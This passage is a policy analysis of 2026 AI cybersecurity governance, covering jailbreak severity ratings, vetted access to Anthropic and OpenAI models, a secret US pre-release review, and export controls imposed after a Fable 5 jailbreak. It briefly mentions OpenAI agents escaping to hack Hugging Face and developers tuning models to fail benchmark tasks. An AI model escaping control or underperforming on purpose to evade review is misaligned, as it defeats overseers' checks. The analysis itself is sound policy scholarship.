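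- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak would score high on every measure if anyone could find it online and it reliably gave beginners an expert's skills across many kinds of attack. The jailbreak that led to the June restrictions would probably have scored low on capability gain, because Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws.

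A score can go out of date because capability gain and discoverability depend on the world outside the model. A jailbreak becomes more severe once someone posts it online, and less severe once a free model can do the same thing, even if the developer has fixed nothing. A government that used the scores would need to know when they were last checked.

Scores may also depend on who assigns them. A developer has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores, while a government may care more about the worst plausible case. A shared scale at least focuses their disagreement on particular criteria, but it does not settle how high a score must be before a government may restrict a model.

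Anthropic published the draft for comment in early July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It also opened a channel for anyone to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers aren't paid for their reports, but they can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes entirely, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

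In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the CVSS scores that security teams use for software flaws. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). These closely resemble three of Anthropic's criteria. The idea has spread beyond Anthropic, but the Forum's system is still a proposal from the industry it would apply to.

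### Who gets protection first

Programmes that restrict access to vetted users leave some organisations waiting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Three of the others, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products, and their competitors may struggle to match what they can build with the model. No elected body chose the order in which organisations got access, and NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got it only in the June expansion.

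Access also depends on money and staff. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that Mythos 5 widened the gap between "haves and have-nots" because users needed both approval and a large budget. Prices have since fallen. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. But a small hospital may have nobody who can meet the security requirements, judge the model's findings and install the repairs.

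Members also have to trust the developer with sensitive information. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, and the data may well describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members with personal accounts that it would use their data to improve its models, even if they had opted out. After complaints, it said they could still opt out of training and that it wanted the data only to prevent misuse, according to Johnson.

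The developers reply that releasing these abilities to everyone at once would also help attackers. There is also a good case for starting with the makers of widely used software. If Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits, whether or not it belongs to a programme. The early results fit this argument. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. However, starting with software makers does not fix flaws in a hospital's own systems or protect hospitals that install updates late.

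Both companies have also tried to reach those left out. OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Anthropic is building Mythos 5 into security tools that defenders already use. These tools return only certain results, such as a description of a flaw or a suggested patch, and refuse requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. This could help small organisations most, because the developer can restrict what the tool does instead of vetting everyone who uses it.

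When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over the work. The October reforms brought clearer rules and made the US government a partner in the highest tier, but Anthropic still runs the programme.

### How long the head start lasts

Vetting protects defenders only while attackers lack a comparable model. Open-weight models are the main threat to that protection because anyone can download them without vetting. In June Anthropic expected comparable models to spread within six to twelve months, as Cheng and colleagues had in May, and warned that other companies might release them without safeguards against misuse (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*). That six-to-twelve-month period has now begun.

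AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which suggests an even shorter wait. Mythos Preview was announced in April, so an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November. Open-weight models may take longer to catch up at writing exploits. Kimi K3, for example, was still far behind the leading US models on exploits for Chrome. But even on the slower forecast, defenders have only about a year.

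The vetted group will keep some advantage, because its members also get each new model first. But the head start begins when a developer first restricts an ability, not when a particular defender gets access. If an open-weight equivalent appears seven months after the restriction and a water company waits five months for approval, the company has two months left to find and repair its flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the slow part of the work, now that models can find so many. More engineers to install repairs might help the water company as much as earlier access to the model.

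## The US framework for reviewing models before release

Developers mostly run these vetting programmes themselves, so they largely decide which hospitals, banks and software makers get a model first. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a way for the US government to examine a model before those users get it and to help choose the users. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot impose new duties on private companies without a law behind it, and all of this order's requests to developers are voluntary.

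The White House postponed the signing in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, and the signed order cut this to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The signed order also specifies, as the draft did not, that the Commerce Department will contribute through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

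### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

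This label applies only to models that pass a secret test of cyber skills, however capable they are otherwise. Under the order's text, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The NSA director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. "Determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has passed it, and critics such as Liu assume the director does both. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The agency can indeed benchmark any model it can obtain, including one already on sale, but the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased one.

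Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the trusted partners who will get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", though many accounts, including EDUCAUSE's, describe them as a period before public release. The order sets no date or minimum wait for public release.

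The order also tries to help organisations that private vetting programmes may not reach. Section 2 directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It provides no funding for this.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only how agencies may read section 3. Section 5 preserves any power an agency already has by law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's models.

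### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2 also gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, decide which repairs come first and help distribute the patches. If three banks used similar models to check the same free software library in one week, the library's volunteer maintainers might receive three differently worded reports of one flaw, along with several false alarms. A clearinghouse could merge these into one confirmed report for the maintainers, perhaps with a patch.

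The deadline was 2 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July and said it was already taking in and ranking flaws. The White House did not identify the participating companies, their terms or the program's legal basis, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit over GOLD EAGLE and the review framework.

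Companies may hesitate to report flaws if doing so could expose them to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection, but it expires unless Congress renews it. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed an extension to 11 December, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). A senior official had said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The act does not specifically mention AI, so it is unclear how far it protects companies that share flaws found by AI models.

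### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company has nearly finished a model and wants to give 40 banks, utilities and software makers access before the public. On day 0, it asks the government whether the model is covered. The order doesn't require this request, name an office to receive it, or specify how finished the model should be.

The NSA then tests the model. It has no deadline, so this example assumes that testing takes ten days and that the director designates the model as covered on day 10. The company cannot check this decision against the threshold because the threshold is classified, although officials may share their assessment "as appropriate". The order provides no appeal procedure, and under section 5 it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

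The company now gives officials access to the model. The 30-day limit applies to covered models, so the ten days of waiting probably do not count towards it, and access could last until day 40. The framework must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property. But the order does not specify what officials should test, what counts as a failure or whether they must tell the company what they find. If they discover something alarming on day 39, the order gives them no power to extend the review, and the company has no duty to change anything.

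The company and the officials choose the trusted partners. The order gives them two aims, to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it sets no criteria and no deadline. It also does not specify who makes the final decision if, for example, officials object to 15 of the 40 organisations. Those 15 cannot challenge the decision and may never learn that they were considered.

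On day 40, the other 25 organisations get the model. The company could release it to the public the same day or wait six months. If the company improves the model's coding skills on day 60, the order leaves open whether the new version needs another review. This gap is serious because an update can make a model better at cyberattacks, as happened with Mythos Preview.

In this example, the review delays access for the first users by 40 days. During that time, the utilities cannot use the model to find flaws in their own systems, while foreign developers can keep working on rival models. The delay may be worthwhile if officials find a danger that the company missed, but the order does not guarantee that they will look for one beyond the benchmark.

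### The August framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn these provisions into a working framework. On 3 August an official said it was final, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not publish the document, disclose the tests or give a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026).

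The next day officials presented the framework to selected companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Google was also there. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those present agreed to the arrangement, but one of her sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

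Outsiders know about its contents mainly from anonymous people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If this account is right, the framework could reach beyond the cyber skills in the order, such as to models that are dangerous in biology. It could also let officials reach different conclusions about two similar models without breaking any rule.

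The framework excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release. Officials told companies they might add open models later, Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal. The exclusion spares open-weight developers a delay, but Nolan reported that some of them worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The framework therefore also doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington.

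During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. Such a limit would reduce the risk that a company uses a dangerous model internally before releasing it, a risk most proposals for AI rules overlook. An unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But the limit could also slow the engineers who would have to fix any problems the reviewers found.

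Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the company has less time to fix any problems. A flaw that requires retraining could easily take longer than 30 days to fix, and by then the company may already have promised customers a launch date.

Nobody outside the process knows who the trusted partners are or whether they include foreign governments. Conner (2026) also asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If AISI counted as an "other trusted partner", it might have to wait until the US review was over.

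### The fight to see it

The official who announced the framework said it was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Although the public could not read the rules, the administration told companies it would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

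Several people and groups asked to see them. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. He argued that "final agency decisions like this are textbook public records". Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, according to the Center for American Progress. Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September.

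Justin Hendrix, the editor of a news site, supported the lawsuit in his *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Josh Becker, a California state senator, also supported it, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). California's lawmakers were considering their own AI standards without knowing what the federal framework required. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework's text published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

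The White House science office released 132 pages in mid-September but blacked out nearly everything of substance. Marcus learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had still declined to produce the key documents.

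The Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, refused the request in a letter of 30 October. It withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The accompanying index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. It also lists a 24 May draft of the executive order that discusses legal authority, one of the things Protect Democracy most wanted to know about.

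The government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps a few passages are classified, such as those on the threshold. Agencies normally have to release whatever they can reasonably separate from exempt material, but the government said in its letter that it could separate nothing. The third exemption also looks weak, because the framework was finished and officials had already presented it to private companies. The framework was still secret in early November.

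### The case for secrecy

According to Mitchell, the administration's defenders cite national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The security argument is strongest for the benchmarks. A foreign intelligence service would learn from a published threshold what level of skill the United States considers dangerous, and might learn from the tasks which attacks worry it most. A published list of trusted partners would also help thieves choose whose accounts to steal.

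Publication could also help developers game the test. If a model became covered at 60 points out of 100 and the tasks were public, a developer could train its model to fail a few of them and score 59, while leaving it almost as dangerous. But the review is voluntary, so a developer that wants to avoid it can decline to take part. Gaming becomes attractive mainly if companies believe they will be punished for refusing. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers, who have the strongest reason to game the benchmarks, so withholding the benchmarks from the public offers only limited protection.

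None of these arguments is a reason for the government to hide its procedure. Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms of participation and the process for choosing who gets access, but has not asked for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, similarly accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works".

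Secrecy also causes practical problems. Firms that officials did not brief may stay out of the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor. Independent safety researchers cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI published a 37-page report on that incident about six weeks later, and two outside research groups published their own analysis the same day. Other developers cannot learn from the federal review as they could from those reports, because they never see its methods or results.

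The most serious objection is that outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened. If something similar did, the company that lost out would have no published rule to cite, and a court would have little to review.

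### Too weak or too broad

Some critics think the order requires too little of developers. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, credits it with laying the foundation for a mandatory system, because a government benchmark could show when a model has become dangerous. But the order rules out using section 3 to create such a system. Under the order, a developer can skip the review or release a model that officials consider dangerous without penalty. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology.

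Others worry more about what officials can do with so few rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary programme is licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to giving an intelligence agency the central role. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to lead instead, so that the public can see and question its work.

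The two camps disagree mainly about whether a developer can refuse in practice. The review is formally voluntary, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. But a company that refuses has to consider how else the government might act against it, including through export controls and military contracts. A large developer with federal customers may therefore find the review effectively compulsory, while a small one with nothing to lose can ignore it.

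Making the review mandatory would close that gap, but it would also give officials more power unless the law limited their discretion. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require the review and set such limits. Its proposal would let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but would require disclosure, give companies access to the courts and perhaps let Congress overturn the decision. Such a law would take longer to change than a seven-page framework, which is a drawback when models improve every few months. Congress could reduce this problem by fixing the deadlines and appeal rights in law while letting the agencies update the classified tests.

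## Stopping or narrowing a release: the cases of June 2026

The June order let developers refuse a review, but on 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had launched both models three days earlier, shut them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI withheld its new GPT-5.6 from the public at the government's request. Only Anthropic was under a legal order, but in both cases the public had to wait until officials agreed.

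### From a phone call to a shutdown

Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic's choice of users before Fable came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, drawing partly on a Washington Post report. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

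Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable in the days after the launch. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models.

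The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier warning and got 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, but did not persuade the officials. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and by 10 pm Anthropic had taken both models offline.

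David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, blamed Anthropic. He said the company had refused a request to fix a grave vulnerability or withdraw the model, so the government turned to export controls as a last resort (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). In both accounts, the government made a request before it issued an order, but the accounts differ on how serious the problem was. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, Anthropic had very little time to investigate the problem, let alone retrain a filter.

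### The letter and its legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department normally does this by publicly listing an item in its Export Administration Regulations. It can also send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

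The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, so lawyers at first had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description. Just Security guessed the right statute but discussed a power that concerns weapons of mass destruction. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Lutnick had relied on two other provisions.

One is a section, in the 2018 act, on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used this power before. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

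Lutnick's order was much broader than that list of countries. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order also covered deemed exports, in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

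The text states what Anthropic was told to do, but not why. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. He also did not identify any controlled product they would help someone develop or use, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lawyers still have to infer why the Commerce Department counts using a model over the internet as exporting it.

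### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Because of the deemed-export rule, Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. Suppose a software company in Chicago has 200 engineers, three of them on work visas. All 200 use a coding tool that sends requests to Fable through one company account. Anthropic can see the account but not the nationality of the engineer behind each request. If one of the three asks Fable to fix a line of code, Anthropic may have made an unlicensed export even though nothing left Illinois.

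To prevent this, the Chicago company would have to sort its staff by nationality and give some of them a different model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the company would also have to check its automated agents and any products from other suppliers that pass requests to Fable. Anthropic would need every other business customer to do the same, and would have to check individual subscribers itself. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one.

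The order also covered Anthropic employees who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If such orders became common, American developers would find it harder to recruit abroad.

Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown meant that an order about foreigners also affected American customers. But even if Anthropic had wanted to keep its American customers online, any mistake about a user's nationality could have exposed it to prosecution.

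When the government later restored access for some organisations, its exemption covered the approved organisations and their foreign employees, so no one had to sort staff by nationality any more. This was far easier to administer, because Anthropic only had to know which organisation was requesting access.

### Is using a model an export?

Whether the 2018 act covers the order depends on what Anthropic is supposed to have exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its replies and use of the running model.

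Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Anthropic sending a copy to a laboratory abroad would look much like exporting any other software. But customers never receive Fable's weights, so a control on weights would affect the foreign staff at Anthropic who handle them, not ordinary users.

The model's replies reach users. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some item, so a working exploit written by the model might count if someone needed it to use a controlled hacking tool. But Lutnick restricted the whole model, including its help with recipes and tax forms, and did not name the controlled items. Nobody can tell in advance which replies would contain such information.

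The shutdown was about the third possibility, the use of the running model, and the department's own earlier opinions count against it there. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if they do not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Businesses have relied on those opinions ever since, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the department's website after the order. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests its supporters thought the department lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power an agency already has.

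Harvard Law Review expects the department to respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The department could argue that if enough questions can extract a model's abilities, letting foreigners ask them might amount to releasing the technology.

But under the regulations, giving object code to a foreign national in the United States is not a deemed export. Object code is the version of a program that computers run, and with a lot of work, someone can reconstruct from it the readable source code that programmers write. The department also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It would therefore have to explain why the possibility of copying a model through its answers should count when the possibility of reconstructing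 source code does not.

The restriction also covers more countries than the concern behind it. The fear that Chinese military intelligence will use Fable is a stronger reason to keep it from Chinese users than from, for example, a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give that fear a factual basis. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the government's best answer, which is that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop all access first and argue about the technical merits later. This makes sense for a few days but becomes less convincing as the restriction continues and officials have time to write a narrower one.

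Four members of the House, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before controlling an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not need one. His answer explains the usual practice for such letters, but not how Lutnick could invoke the emerging-technology power without following the process that comes with it.

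Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, considered the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and Harvard Law Review calls its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The case for the order is reasonable when applied to model weights or specific dangerous replies, but weak for the blanket ban on use that took effect.

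Legion, a litigation technology company that had been using Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the court to throw out the directive as beyond the government's powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion what it wanted in practice but also removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule.

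### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable.

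These results make it unlikely that the examples in Amazon's report would have helped an attacker much. They are less informative about what the jailbreak might have done elsewhere, because a weak model can match a strong one on an easy flaw and fall far behind on a hard one. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work in the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution. If so, the filter would still have stopped an attempt to build a serious attack. Outsiders cannot check this without the report, and the government has good reasons not to publish a jailbreak.

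The government described the danger in much stronger terms but offered less evidence for it. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Kessler later told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

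Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it does not give the dates of the tests. If CAISI reached this view before 12 June, Lutnick acted against the advice of his department's experts, but if it did so during the negotiations, he may have acted before they had finished testing.

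CAISI and Lutnick could also both have been right by their own standards, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many security experts think this is impossible with current methods. If that was the government's standard, no frontier model on the market would have met it, and evidence that Fable was safer than its rivals would have been irrelevant.

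Anthropic's improved classifier did not meet that standard either. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, which could still let a persistent user succeed once in a hundred or more attempts. Anthropic adds that the replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop a new one.

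More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They know the field well, but they were not neutral. Nvidia, for example, had access to Mythos. Their letter is better evidence that defenders found the models useful than that the jailbreak was harmless.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. But there were also security reasons for the controls. The NSA had wanted them before anyone reported the jailbreak, and Anthropic had warned for two months that a model like this was too dangerous for general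 release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that keeps calling its product "a munition" should expect a government to believe it eventually (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The feud probably made officials less willing to give Anthropic time, but the evidence does not show that they invented the security concern.

### The terms for lifting the controls

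Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick and other officials, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. The government exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic could then restore the model to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

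Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions on its abilities. This makes more sense if the government cared more about who the users were than about what the model could do. It could check a hundred organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but not the public.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 did not go back to everyone who had been due to get it, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other American and international partners.

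In a letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

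Anthropic published four commitments of its own the same day:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the repairs, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws.
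- It will set up teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government, and supply computing power for government tests.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic presents these as proposals for closer cooperation, and much of the first proposal builds on testing the company already did. But Lutnick's power to reimpose the controls gives them more force than an ordinary voluntary agreement. If Anthropic were slow to report a jailbreak, it could lose its newest products again.

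Neither document sets a measurable standard. Anthropic promises to notify officials "quickly" without giving a number of hours, and Lutnick's conditions, as Reuters reported them, do not specify how well a model must resist jailbreaks. The conditions concern how Anthropic behaves, whereas the original order concerned what two models could do. They also apply to future models, so a dispute over one jailbreak gave the government influence over products that Anthropic had not yet built. Other developers could learn from the terms that cooperation helps, but not how safe a model must be to stay on sale.

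### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. Mythos 5 returned to its first users the same day. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public. Instead, at the government's request, it offered a preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described this more softly, saying it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government.

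Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was OpenAI's strongest model for cybersecurity at the time. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. In tests on Firefox and the open-source software behind Chrome, Sol found flaws and some building blocks for exploits, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore judged that the model fell below the "Critical" level in its safety policy. Officials had reason to look closely, since Anthropic had considered a model with similar scores too dangerous for the public in April.

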